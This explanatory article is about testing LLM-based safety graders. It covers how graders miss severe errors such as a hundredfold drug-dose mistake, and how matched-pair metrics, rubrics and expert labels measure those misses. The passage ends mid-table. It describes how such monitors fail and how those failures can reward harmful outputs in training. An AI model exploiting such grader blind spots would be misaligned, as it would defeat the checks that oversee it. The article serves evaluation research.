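# How well LLM-based safety graders distinguish severe output errors from harmless variation

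## What a safety grader does and how it can fail

A safety grader, which many researchers call an "LLM judge", is a language model that judges whether another model's output is harmful or dangerously wrong. Developers make one by writing a prompt for a general-purpose model or by training a model for the task. They use graders mainly because human review is slow and expensive. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compared the safety of OpenAI models using four answers from each model to each of about 9,000 prompts, which comes to about 36,000 answers to review per model. Older automatic scores are cheap, but they measure overlap in wording, so an answer that matches a doctor's almost word for word can score well even if it gives the wrong dose.

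The use of language models as judges has spread quickly in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 134 healthcare studies that used one: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Testing the graders themselves is a separate task, which researchers call meta-evaluation. The meta-evaluation that matters for safety checks whether a grader marks down an error that could injure someone more than a harmless change of wording.

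Most graders look for one of two problems. The first is harmful content, meaning outputs that would help someone do harm, such as usable instructions for a weapon. The OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe allows a broad overview but disallows a detailed, actionable procedure on the same subject. This kind of output is more harmful when it is accurate. The second problem is dangerously wrong advice, where the person asking means no harm and the danger is that the answer is false. A grader could be good at detecting one problem and poor at detecting the other. Much of the evidence on severity, meaning how much harm an error could do if someone acted on it, comes from medical advice, because medicine has harm scales and people qualified to apply them.

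### What goes in and what comes out

In a hypothetical exchange, a patient asks a chatbot how to take the levothyroxine that a doctor has just prescribed for an underactive thyroid. The patient's record shows a dose of 50 micrograms a day. The grader receives at least the patient's request, the chatbot's answer and some instructions. The instructions can be a one-sentence question about whether the answer is safe, or a long written policy.

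Developers sometimes add a trusted reference answer or a source record, which here would be the prescription, to the grader's input. The grader can then compare the dose in the output with the prescribed dose instead of relying on what it learned in training about usual doses.

A grader has more to read when the model under test takes actions as well as writing answers. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six open-weight models as graders of software agents that look up laboratory results and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. The fullest input contained the task, the agent's actions, the record system's replies, the agent's reasoning and its final answer.

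Graders also differ in what they output. The simplest output is a yes/no flag for "unsafe"; Ghafouri's graders returned one along with a confidence, the step at fault and the type of error. Other graders return a score. In the OpenAI training method, a safety score runs from 0, for a severe or definite violation, to 1, for full compliance, with values in between for borderline cases of low severity. When the same team evaluated finished models, it used only two labels, safe and unsafe. Under a two-way split like this, a slightly bad answer either passes or gets the same label as a lethal one.

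A rubric is a fixed list of criteria, and the grader's marks on each criterion add up to a score. A rubric for the thyroid question might give points for saying that the patient should take the tablet once a day, before breakfast, and for explaining what the drug does. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested medical rubrics of this kind, calling the grader separately for each criterion. Some graders use no rubric and only pick the better of two answers.

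Here are four versions of the chatbot's answer, with the verdict that each one deserves.

| Version | Text | Right response from a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | "Take 50 micrograms once a day, half an hour before breakfast. The tablet replaces a hormone from your thyroid, a gland at the front of the neck." | Pass |
| Harmless rewording | "Once a day, thirty minutes before breakfast, take 50 micrograms. Your thyroid, a gland at the front of the neck, makes a hormone that the tablet replaces." | Pass, with the same score |
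| Trivial slip | As the clean version, but with "a gland at the back of the neck" | Pass, perhaps with a small deduction |
| Hundredfold dose error | As the clean version, but with "Take 5 milligrams" | Flag as unsafe, with the lowest score |

Five milligrams is 5,000 micrograms, a hundred times the prescribed dose, and a patient who took it every day could develop a dangerous heart rhythm. Yet the edit changes only two words and makes the written number smaller, while the reworded version looks far more different from the original. The faulty answer would also get full marks on the rubric sketched above, since it still says once a day, before breakfast, and still explains the drug. Farrow and colleagues illustrate their paper with a similar case, in which the same grader, using the same rubric, gave indistinguishable scores to a safe instruction and a hundredfold dose error.

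### Where the verdicts go

Graders are used most visibly to produce benchmark results. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* that language models that grade other models influence both public leaderboards and decisions about what to develop next. A decision to deploy a model can rest on the same kind of score, and Li and colleagues warn of substantial consequences if graders' errors shape such decisions.

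A grader's mistakes have the widest effect when its scores are used to train a model. In the method that OpenAI applied to GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues calculate the model's reward by multiplying the safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. If every version of the thyroid answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness, a grader that gives the 5-milligram version a safety score of 0 reduces its reward to 0. A grader that gives it a 1 makes the reward 0.9, the same as for the correct answer, and training then encourages the overdose as strongly as the right dose. If the grader gives the harmless rewording a 0.5, the reward drops to 0.45 and the model learns to avoid a good sentence.

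### Misses, false alarms and the trouble with accuracy

Passing the dose error is a miss, and flagging the rewording is a false alarm. Every grader makes both kinds of mistake, and overall accuracy, the usual summary figure, counts them equally. When severe errors are rare, a grader that misses most of them can therefore score higher than one that catches them but raises a few more false alarms.

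If five of 1,000 answers contain the hundredfold dose error and the rest are safe, a grader that passes everything is 99.5% accurate but misses all five errors that could hurt someone. A grader that flags all five but also raises 50 false alarms is 95% accurate. A developer who compared only accuracy would choose the first grader.

However, only 5 of the cautious grader's 55 flags point to an actual error, and people who have to check so many false alarms may well stop checking carefully. Even a strong grader can have this problem when faults are rare. Ghafouri estimated that if 1% of clinical runs contained a fault, only a quarter of the warnings from the study's strongest grader would be correct. If 5% of runs contained a fault, 63% of the warnings would be correct.

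One grader in the same study had good overall figures but missed severe errors. MedGemma 27B, a medically tuned model, flagged only 3% of the correct runs and caught 78% of all the planted faults, but it passed four of the nine cases in which Ghafouri had multiplied a medication dose by ten. The other five graders, including Gemma 3 27B, the general-purpose model of the same size, caught all nine under the same conditions. Nine cases are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely, but they're enough to show that a grader with a low false-alarm rate and a respectable detection rate can still miss severe errors.

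A grader can also describe an error and pass the answer anyway. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found that in nine, the grader had written that a value reported by the agent contradicted the hospital record. Doddapaneni and colleagues saw the same thing in general-purpose tasks, where graders sometimes described a flaw but did not lower the score for it.

### Testing with matched pairs

If a tester gives a grader a mixed set of answers, the ones with dose errors may also be longer or clumsier than the rest, so the grader can do well by reacting to length or clumsiness instead of the errors. A matched pair rules this out. The tester copies an answer, plants one known error in the copy, changes nothing else and submits both to the grader separately. Researchers call this error injection. Apart from some run-to-run noise (Ghafouri's graders repeated their verdicts 93.4% of the time),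 any difference between the two verdicts must come from the error.

The clean twin matters just as much, because it exposes a grader that flags nearly everything. In one condition, Ghafouri gave the six graders only the task and the agent's final answer. None of the most dangerous faults had changed that answer, so the input contained nothing to detect. The graders still flagged 89% of these faults, because they flagged many runs, including 56% of the correct ones. Measures built on pairs don't count such flags as successes.

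A tester can use these pairs to probe a grader by replacing the clean answer with the harmless rewording and checking that the verdict stays the same. A second probe makes the error gradually more severe. For the thyroid answer, the steps might be the misplaced gland, a tenfold dose and then the hundredfold dose, and the score should worsen each time. Someone first has to rank the errors by harm, using clinical judgement or a fixed rule, but after that the tester only compares the grader's verdicts with one another.

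Of the three probes, only comparison with experts can test whether a grader's threshold for "unsafe" matches doctors' judgment. A grader might rank every error correctly by severity and still set that threshold where no doctor would.

### Where the method came from

Planting errors to test a checker is an old idea in software. In mutation testing, programmers put bugs into copies of a program, for example by changing an "and" to an "or", and measure the share of these altered copies, or mutants, that their tests catch. Richard Lipton proposed the idea in a student paper in 1971, and researchers usually cite the 1978 article he wrote with Richard DeMillo and Fred Sayward.

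Some edits make no difference to what a program does. They are a nuisance for software testers, because no test can catch them and weeding them out takes work, but grader studies create them deliberately. Ghafouri included 416 runs with a planted fault and 60 with a harmless edit, such as reordered fields or a trailing zero on a number that left its value unchanged.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this style of testing to language software with a method called CheckList. They argued that accuracy on held-out data, the examples developers keep back from training, often overstates how well a system works. The rewording and severity probes derive directly from two of their test types. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the result, while a directional expectation test checks that the result moves in a known direction after a change, or at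 least not in the opposite one.

They tried both on programs that rate text as positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another in an airline tweet changed the rating given by Google's commercial service in 20.8% of tests. Adding a phrase like "You are lame" made the rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of tests. The tests don't require labeled tweets because they only compare ratings before and after an edit.

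Doddapaneni and colleagues then applied the method to graders. They took GPT-4-Turbo's answers to general questions, had the same model insert flaws, and checked the results by hand. The final set contained 1,884 flawed answers and 516 harmless variations. On average, the five models tested as graders missed the drop in quality more than half the time.

The harmless variations were as informative as the flaws. When GPT-4-Turbo graded single answers and explained its scores, 54% of the planted factual errors left the score unchanged. Adding a rubric raised that to 73%, but it also made the grader steadier on harmless edits, leaving the score unchanged in 96% of cases instead of 71%. Llama-3-70B-Instruct showed the opposite imbalance. When given a reference answer, it gave full marks to just 1% of the answers with factual errors but to only 13% of the harmless variations, a problem that testing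 on flawed answers alone would have missed.

Newer models have replaced all of these graders, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. More importantly for safety, the study didn't rank its flaws by harm. They include bad grammar, ignored formatting, arithmetic slips and false facts, and a misspelt word counts as much as a wrong number. Two graders could therefore have the same average even if one caught every dangerous flaw and the other missed them all. Farrow and colleagues and Ghafouri also used matched copies, but they chose errors based on how they could affect a patient's care.

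## How a grader's ability to separate errors is measured

A test on matched pairs leaves the tester with two verdicts per pair. Researchers boil these down to a single figure in several ways, and the same grader can look capable by one figure and useless by another. Suppose a grader gives these yes/no verdicts on 100 pairs:

| | Flags the faulty version | Passes the faulty version |
|---|---|---|
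| **Flags the clean version** | 35 pairs | 5 pairs |
| **Passes the clean version** | 45 pairs | 15 pairs |

The grader flagged 80 of the 100 faulty versions, so its detection rate, which many papers call recall, is 80%. It also flagged 40 of the 100 clean ones.

A detection rate alone is weak evidence that a grader can tell faulty outputs from clean ones. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the records of a simulated customer-support agent and had two language models grade them. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 clean runs.

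### Flag difference and paired win rate

The flag difference, written Δ, counts only the pairs in which the two verdicts differ:

Δ = (faulty-only flags − clean-only flags) / all pairs = (45 − 5) / 100 = 0.40

The 35 pairs in which the grader flagged both versions cancel out, as do the 15 in which it passed both. Δ therefore also equals the flag rate on the faulty versions minus the flag rate on the clean ones, which here is 80% minus 40%, or 0.40. A grader that flags everything scores 0. Mohammadi's Llama grader scored −0.01.

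A Δ of 0.40 could also come from a grader that catches 40% of errors and never raises a false alarm, or from one that catches every error and flags 60% of clean answers, though these graders suit different jobs. Like accuracy, Δ weights a miss and a false alarm equally, which is questionable when a miss could kill someone. In Ghafouri's hospital-record test, gpt-oss 120B caught 96% of the planted faults and flagged 14% of the correct runs, while Gemma 3 27B caught 85% and flagged 3%. Gemma had the higher Δ (0.81 against 0.77), but a hospital able to check the extra false alarms might reasonably prefer gpt-oss.

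Many graders return a score instead of a flag. For these, testers can use the paired win rate, the share of pairs in which the clean version gets the better score, with ties counting as half:

Paired win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / all pairs

A grader that cannot tell the versions apart has a win rate of 0.5. The formula also works for yes/no verdicts if a pass counts as a better score than a flag. The example grader then has 45 wins, 50 ties and 5 losses, so its win rate is (45 + 25) / 100 = 0.70. For yes/no verdicts the win rate always equals (1 + Δ) / 2, so it gives no information beyond Δ. It is more informative with scores, because it also reflects cases where the grader gives an error a lower score without flagging it.

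The names of these measures can cause confusion. Farrow and colleagues call the win rate "paired AUROC". *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) calls it "paired discrimination", but Ghafouri and Mohammadi use that term for Δ. A paired discrimination of 0.5 is therefore chance performance if the term means the win rate, but a fair result if it means Δ.

The win rate also doesn't show how many pairs were tied. A grader that scored the faulty version lower in 70 pairs and higher in the other 30 would have the same win rate of 0.70 as the example grader, which put only five pairs in the wrong order but tied on 50. Nor does the win rate reflect the size of the score difference. If a hundredfold dose error lowers the score by one point out of 100, the pair counts as much as if the error had lowered it by 90.

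### From pairs to single answers

A grader in use has to flag or pass a single answer without a clean version to compare it with. Fox and colleagues therefore treat the paired win rate as an upper limit on a grader's performance, and report separate figures for single answers.

One of these is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, a tester moves the cut-off for a flag from the lowest possible score to the highest and plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each step. The area under it has a simple meaning:

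AUROC = probability that a random faulty answer scores worse than a random clean answer, with ties counting as half

Unlike the paired win rate, the AUROC compares each faulty answer with every clean answer, not just its own clean version. For example, suppose a grader scores the clean version 90 and the faulty version 80 in one pair, and 70 and 60 in another pair about a harder question. It orders both pairs correctly, so its paired win rate is 1. But the faulty answer with 80 scores higher than the clean answer with 70, so only three of the four possible comparisons are correct and the AUROC is 0.75. Any cut-off that flags both faulty answers would also flag the clean answer that scored 70.

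Fox and colleagues had a GPT-family model grade clinical notes from which they had deleted one fact. The best of their eight basic grader designs had a paired win rate of 0.634 on these notes but an AUROC of only 0.575. At the cut-off they fixed in advance, this design flagged 8.3% of the faulty notes and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

AUROC helps distinguish a better grader from one that merely flags more. Fox and colleagues tested two prompts on 300 clinical texts that physicians had labelled. The longer prompt asked for completeness as well as accuracy. It raised the share of errors the grader caught from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 52.8% to 72.9%. AUROC was about 0.80 with either prompt, so the longer prompt had lowered the threshold for flagging without improving the grader's ability to separate errors.

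AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, including ones that no developer would choose. Much of a grader's area under the curve can come from false-alarm rates of 50% or more. Fox and colleagues therefore also report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. At that limit, their best basic design had a detection rate of 51.3% on the physician-labelled texts.

### How many flags are correct

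None of these figures says how often a flag will be right in use, because that depends on how common errors are. If p is the share of outputs that contain an error, then:

Share of flags that are correct = (p × detection rate) / (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

In the example test, half of the outputs were faulty by design, and 80 of the grader's 120 flags (67%) were correct. If only 1% of 10,000 outputs were faulty, the same grader would flag 80 of the 100 faulty outputs and 3,960 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 80 of its 4,040 flags, or about 2%, would be correct. The percentage falls because clean outputs now outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1, even though the grader flags the same share of each as before.

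When errors are rare, the share of a grader's flags that are correct depends heavily on its false-alarm rate, which small tests measure imprecisely. When Mohammadi told Qwen2.5 14B to check every step of each run, it flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate still extends to 3.6%. If 5% of runs contained a fault, all of the grader's flags would be correct at the observed false-alarm rate of zero, but only 55% would be correct at a rate of 3.6%.

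This share also doesn't account for missed errors. A grader that flags one blatant error and passes everything else scores 100%, however many errors it missed.

### Agreement beyond chance

Where the correct verdicts come from human experts, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, written κ. It corrects the rate of agreement for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

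A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each label appears in the grader's verdicts and in the true labels. In the example, the grader's verdict is correct for 140 of the 200 outputs, or 70%. The grader flags 60% of outputs and half of all outputs are faulty, so its verdicts would match the true labels by chance 50% of the time (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). That gives κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

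When only 1% of outputs are faulty, the same grader is correct 60.2% of the time, compared with 59.4% expected by chance, and κ falls to 0.02. So κ values from two tests aren't comparable unless errors were about equally common in both.

Kappa can also be low for human raters who rarely disagree. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators whether certain edits altered what a sentence claimed. For rewrites in a more formal style, the annotators agreed 97.6% of the time, but a version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.32 because nearly every label was "no change". A quality threshold based on kappa would have excluded one of the study's cleanest sets of edits.

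Standard kappa also gives every disagreement the same weight. A grader that disagrees with doctors about ten spelling mistakes gets the same kappa as one that disagrees with them about ten overdoses.

### Invariance and sensitivity to real change

The tests described so far use only faulty copies. Chen and colleagues also include copies with harmless edits, and they report two numbers for each grader. Invariance (S) is the share of harmless edits that leave the grader's verdict unchanged. Sensitivity to real change (R) is how often the grader's verdict changes when an edit changes the correct verdict. As with the thyroid answers, the size of an edit does not matter.

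In the 100-pair example, the grader gives different verdicts in 50 pairs, so R is 0.50. That is higher than Δ because R, as Chen and colleagues define it, counts any change of verdict, including the five pairs in which the grader flagged the clean version and passed the faulty one. S can't be calculated from this example because it contains no harmless edits.

A grader that ignores harmless rewording won't necessarily detect errors. Chen and colleagues prove this with an artificial grader that keeps its verdict with probability s after a harmless edit and switches it with probability r after a real change. Because no edit is both harmless and a real change, s and r can be set independently to produce any combination of S and R from 0 to 1, so neither number limits the other.

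A grader that passes everything never changes its verdict, so it has perfect invariance (S = 1) but R = 0. It would do very well in a study that tested only whether verdicts stay the same when length or formatting changes. A grader that switches its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues argue against merging the two numbers into one score because averaging them gives both graders 0.5, the same as a mediocre grader that actually reads the text.

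Comparing graders on R alone is also unfair, because a grader can become more sensitive by changing its verdict more readily after any edit, including harmless ones. Suppose grader A changes its verdict after 90% of real changes and 90% of harmless edits, while grader B changes its verdict after 10% of real changes and 9% of harmless edits. A looks nine times as sensitive. But if both graders return scores, a tester can move their cut-offs, and B may keep its verdict on more harmless edits than A at every level of sensitivity. In that case B is the better grader, and its low R only reflects where its cut-off was set. Setting the cut-offs so that the graders have similar invariance before comparing R avoids this problem.

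Chen and colleagues did this with seven graders across four domains. The graders judged whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports, so the study didn't test safety. The real changes made the claim broader or more certain, for instance by turning a result about one basin into a result about all basins or by deleting the word "may". The harmless edits changed the formatting, clause order or formality.

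A language model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them, but people decided which edits were real changes. Three annotators saw each pair without knowing which sentence was the original, and identified which one, if either, went beyond the evidence. A model making these decisions could miss the same errors as the graders. In an earlier version of the test, the checking model could veto edits, and it rejected all 12 verified edits that made a claim more forceful. Its responses identified each change but classed it as unimportant. The final test used 246 real changes and 96 harmless edits, after Chen and colleagues dropped two kinds of rewording that the annotators couldn't agree were harmless.

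Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off for each grader's scores at which invariance was at least 0.90. On average, the seven graders kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits (invariance) but changed it after only 31.9% of real changes (sensitivity). The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a sensitivity of 0.561. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest sensitivity, 0.093, but would have ranked above Haiku on a test of invariance alone, because its invariance of 0.979 was among the highest.

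Haiku's result also shows why R should be read alongside S. Most of the 56.1% must be a response to the real changes, because noise would also affect harmless edits, and there Haiku's verdict changed only 8.3% of the time. R alone would leave this unclear, since Haiku gave the same score only 41% of the time when it scored the same sentence twice.

The graders were matched fairly loosely, with invariance at the chosen cut-offs ranging from 0.906 to 0.979, and part of the spread in R may come from that. Every grader used at least seven different scores, but some clustered on so few of them that only a handful of cut-offs were usable (two for GLM-4.7 Flash). Most of the seven graders were also small, cheap models. The method should carry over to safety graders, as should the warning that consistent scores are not evidence that a grader detects errors. The 0.319 figure may not, because it was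 measured on overclaiming in science, and a missing "may" is a much subtler change than a dose a hundred times too high. Chen and colleagues think earlier researchers overlooked the gap partly because many of the labels in public test sets can be predicted from surface features such as length.

### The missing comparison between severe and harmless

Suppose a grader scores the clean thyroid answer from the previous section at 90, the harmless rewording at 80 and the version with the hundredfold dose error at 85. The version with the dose error scores below the clean answer, so the pair counts as a win, and a grader that always behaved this way would have a perfect paired win rate. It would also score an answer that could kill the patient higher than a safe rewording. A model trained with these scores as its reward would learn to avoid the rewording more strongly than the overdose.

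A tester can calculate Δ separately for each level of severity, as Ghafouri did, to see whether the grader flags more of the severe errors. But this compares errors only with their own clean twins, so it leaves out the rewording. The two-part profile comes closer to measuring whether the grader separates errors from harmless variation, because it includes harmless edits. With a pass mark of 87, this grader flags both the rewording and the dose error, and with a pass mark of 82 it flags only the rewording. No pass mark flags the error without also flagging the rewording, so the grader's R at high invariance would be 0, and the profile would reveal the fault.

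However, the profile pools all real changes. One grader might flag every misplaced gland and pass every overdose while another did the reverse, and if the test contained equal numbers of both errors, the two graders would have identical profiles. The missing figure is the probability that a severe error costs more points than a harmless edit. To calculate it, a tester needs three versions of each answer: the clean one, a harmless edit and a severe error. The cost of an edit is the clean score minus the edited score. Then:

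Severe-against-harmless win rate = (cases where the severe error costs more + ½ × ties) / all cases

In the thyroid example, the dose error lowers the score by 5 points and the rewording lowers it by 10, so the case counts as a loss. Over many cases, a grader that couldn't tell severe errors from harmless edits would get about 0.5, and one that always penalised the severe error more would get 1. When all three versions come from the same answer, the tester only has to check whether the version with the severe error scores lower than the reworded one. When the severe and harmless edits come from different answers, the tester has to compare the drops in score, because the clean answers may have different scores.

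Comparing average deductions can mislead, although it is simpler. If a grader deducts 5 points for each of nine dose errors, 95 for a tenth, and 10 for every rewording, the average deduction is 14 for dose errors and 10 for rewordings. The grader appears to treat dose errors as worse, even though it penalised the rewording more in nine cases out of ten.

For yes/no graders, the formula becomes (1 + flag rate on severe errors − flag rate on harmless edits) / 2. A grader that flagged 90% of severe errors and 20% of harmless edits would get 0.85. Like the ordinary win rate, this score doesn't measure the size of the gap, so a developer who wants a safety margin would have to require a minimum gap, say 30 points.

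Some existing tests include most of what is needed to measure whether a grader can separate severe errors from harmless variation. Ghafouri's test includes both harmless edits and faults at four levels of potential harm, but the study evaluates the harmless edits separately and doesn't compare their effect with that of the most severe faults. Chen and colleagues' test includes many harmless edits and real changes but has no severity scale.

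### Ranking and strictness

Even a grader that ranks every answer correctly can give wrong verdicts if its scores are too high or too low overall. With a pass mark of 60, a grader that scores the clean answer at 80, the rewording at 78 and the dose error at 50 gets all three verdicts right. A stricter grader that scores every answer 25 points lower flags all three, and a more lenient one that scores every answer 15 points higher passes all three, including the dose error at 65. All three graders rank the answers identically, so they have the same paired win rate, AUROC and severe-against-harmless win rate.

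Correlation has the same limitation. Pearson's r, the usual version, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together:

r = covariance of the two sets of scores / (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

Adding 25 points to every score a grader gives, or subtracting 25, doesn't change the scores' correlation (r) with doctors' ratings. A high correlation therefore can't show that the grader would separate severe errors from harmless variation at the same point doctors would.

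An audit of essay grading gives an idea of how large differences in strictness can be. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. By correlation with the human scores, the models were almost interchangeable, with r between 0.47 and 0.56. Their average scores were far apart. Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points between two models whose correlations were 0.50 and 0.53. (Sunkavalli calls strictness "severity", as research on human raters does.)

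Quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, is affected by strictness but doesn't isolate it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same weighted kappa, 0.35 and 0.36, although Opus was 91 points stricter.

Such differences change which essays fail when a pass mark is applied. With the mark at 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, meaning that the human reference had passed them. Sunkavalli then corrected Nova Lite's average offset using 100 essays with human scores. This reduced the wrongly failed essays to 10% of the set, but another 16% now wrongly passed. Correcting for strictness removes only the average offset, and the grader still ranks some essays differently from the human scorers.

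A grader's strictness can also change when the underlying model changes, even if the prompt stays the same. Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points. Essay scores can't be used to predict how far a safety grader's scores would shift, but if they fell by that much and the developer kept the same pass mark, the grader would flag many more answers even though the answers were no more dangerous than before.

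## Where the correct severity label comes from

All of these measures need ground truth, the labels that a tester takes as correct. The thyroid answers are easy to label, because a hundredfold overdose is clearly worse than misstating where the gland is. Most errors are harder to label. If the chatbot tells the patient to take the tablet with breakfast instead of half an hour before it, the body absorbs less of the drug. One doctor might call that a small slip, while another might worry about months of undertreatment.

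A severity label combines the claim that an output contains an error with a claim about how much harm the error could do. A tester can have very strong evidence that the error exists, but the claim about harm rests on someone's judgement, even when a rule or rubric makes that judgement hard to see.

### Expert ratings

Experts are an obvious source of severity labels. For *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) had six board-certified radiologists, all co-investigators in the study, compare the original report for each of 50 chest X-ray studies with four candidate reports, for a total of 200 pairs. The radiologists counted errors in six categories, such as a false finding, a missing finding or a wrong location, and separated clinically significant errors from insignificant ones.

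Yu and colleagues took the candidates from a public collection of existing reports rather than generating them with a model, choosing those that scored closest to the original on four automatic metrics. The errors are therefore mismatches between one report and another, and they may not resemble a language model's mistakes. Yu and colleagues also note that the set concentrates on fairly good reports. Because the original report served as the standard, any mistake in it carries over into the labels.

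The radiologists often disagreed on error counts. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated the correlation between each pair of radiologists' counts and averaged the results separately for each error category and each of the four metrics. The averages ranged from 0.118 to 0.553 for significant errors and from −0.057 to 0.321 for insignificant ones. The mean of the 24 figures is about 0.35 for significant errors and 0.14 for insignificant ones.

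These figures may overstate how much the radiologists disagreed. Many reports may have no errors in a given category, and correlations between lists of mostly zeros are unstable. Two radiologists who spot the same mistake but file it under different categories also count as disagreeing. But correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness, so it hides some disagreement.

Averaging several raters helps, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how well the average of k raters would correlate with the average of another k similar raters:

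Reliability of the average = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the mean correlation between two individual raters. With six raters, an r of 0.35 gives a reliability of about 0.76, and an r of 0.14 gives about 0.49. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the raters are equally good and don't share blind spots. It suggests that the six radiologists' average is a usable label for significant errors but a poor one for insignificant errors. This is a problem for measuring false alarms, because a grader should mostly let insignificant errors pass.

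ReXVal also doesn't include the raters' reasons for their error counts, an omission that Li and colleagues criticise in *ReEvalMed*. If one radiologist reports a significant error and another doesn't, a tester can't tell whether the second one overlooked it or saw it and thought it harmless. Asking raters to explain their counts takes longer, but it would distinguish oversights from clinical disagreement.

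Expert ratings are more relevant when the experts rate real model outputs. For *MedVAL-Bench*, 12 physicians marked clinically significant errors in 840 texts that language models generated for six tasks. Even a set of that size may contain few examples of any one kind of severe error, because nobody controls which errors the models make.

### Reference documents

Testers can save experts' time by treating an existing document as the right answer and counting every difference from it as an error. The thyroid patient's prescription works well for checking the dose, but it can't be used to check where the thyroid gland is.

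Fox and colleagues checked whether doctors' notes could play the same role in a study of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. They used two public datasets that pair consultation transcripts with notes written by clinicians. A language model compared 98 of these reference notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, meaning one that could change how someone understood or managed the patient's condition.

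The 53 notes from PriMock57, a set of British primary-care consultations with actors as patients, averaged 10.7 material discrepancies each. The 45 notes from ACI-Bench, a set of simulated American consultations, averaged 7.1. Missing facts were the most common problem in both sets. Some notes also turned a doctor's guess, such as "i think you've got a little contusion", into a firm diagnosis. Across both sets, 488 of the 1,733 discrepancies of all sizes counted as critical under the grading rubric.

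The finding that every note failed is less serious than it sounds, because a single model audited them to a strict standard and the PriMock57 notes are terse by design. A detail that a doctor leaves out isn't necessarily a mistake. The audit was able to pass notes, since 81 of the 98 passed a re-check after repairs, but those repairs had targeted exactly the problems the audit had listed. The number of discrepancies per note is therefore uncertain, but the audit would have to have overcounted them by a very wide margin for these notes to serve as a complete answer key.

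A flawed reference can make a test too harsh or too lenient. If a scribe correctly records an allergy that the doctor's note left out, the scribe appears to have invented it. If both notes leave the allergy out, the scribe's note appears complete.

Fox and colleagues built their own answer key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts that a complete note should contain, and further model calls audited each list. The team tested this method on consultations it had written itself, for which it already had lists of the required facts. In the 27 consultations whose new lists passed the audit, the method recovered 646 of the 650 required facts (99.4%). It also listed many more facts than the team had, 42.4 per consultation compared with 24.1, so the team had to separate core facts from background.

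A transcript can show what the patient and doctor said, but not which of those facts belong in the note. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent clinical labels showing that the omissions they study count as documentation failures.

### Severity grades under a written rubric

The models then graded how much each fact mattered, and at first they agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. Two frontier models, successive generations of the same family, graded 171 matched items that a scribe could plausibly get wrong, without written criteria. They gave the same grade 66% of the time, but κ was only 0.177. The disagreement was lopsided. One model graded 52 items "supporting", the middle grade, and the other graded 37 of those "critical".

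Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with three grades. An error is critical if a competent clinician would plausibly act differently because of it, or if it removes a safeguard such as an allergy warning. It is supporting if it weakens the record without affecting care, and peripheral if it neither weakens the record nor affects care. A grader torn between two grades takes the lower one.

With this rubric, κ rose to 0.662, but the rubric may not explain the whole increase, because the two figures come from different pairs of models and different items. The second pair came from two separate model families and graded 683 items. Repeating the original, harder comparison of matched items with the rubric provides better evidence. In that test, κ was between 0.50 and 0.56.

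The rubric also made the grades more severe. On 472 items that one model family graded both ways, it increased the share of critical grades from 51% to 64%. Two models that follow the same instructions can agree closely and both be too harsh.

Clinicians partly checked the rubric-based grades. A clinician with no other part in the study graded 12 findings from a related audit of commercial scribes without seeing the rubric-based grades, and matched nine of them exactly. A physician author graded 20 other findings and matched 16. In total, 25 of 32 grades matched exactly, and the other seven were one grade apart. On a three-grade scale, being within one grade only rules out confusing critical errors with peripheral ones. The independent clinician sometimes graded lower than the rubric-based grades, while the physician author sometimes graded higher. Because they graded different findings,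 it is unknown how often they would have agreed with each other.

In the thyroid answers, the hundredfold overdose would count as critical under the rubric and the misplaced gland as peripheral. But the rubric's standard examples of critical errors include a wrong dose, so 60 micrograms instead of 50 might well get the same grade as 5 milligrams. Three grades are enough to separate severe errors from harmless ones, but not to test whether a grader's score keeps falling as an overdose gets larger.

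### Rule-based harm scales

A tester who wants to avoid case-by-case judgement can fix the grades in advance with a rule. Ghafouri did this for the simulated hospital-record test, using a scale from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention. The current index from NCC MERP (2022) has nine categories, A to I, which Ghafouri grouped into four levels of potential harm:

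| Index categories | What the index describes | Ghafouri's level |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | Circumstances that could cause an error, or an error that did not reach the patient | S0: no plausible effect on the patient |
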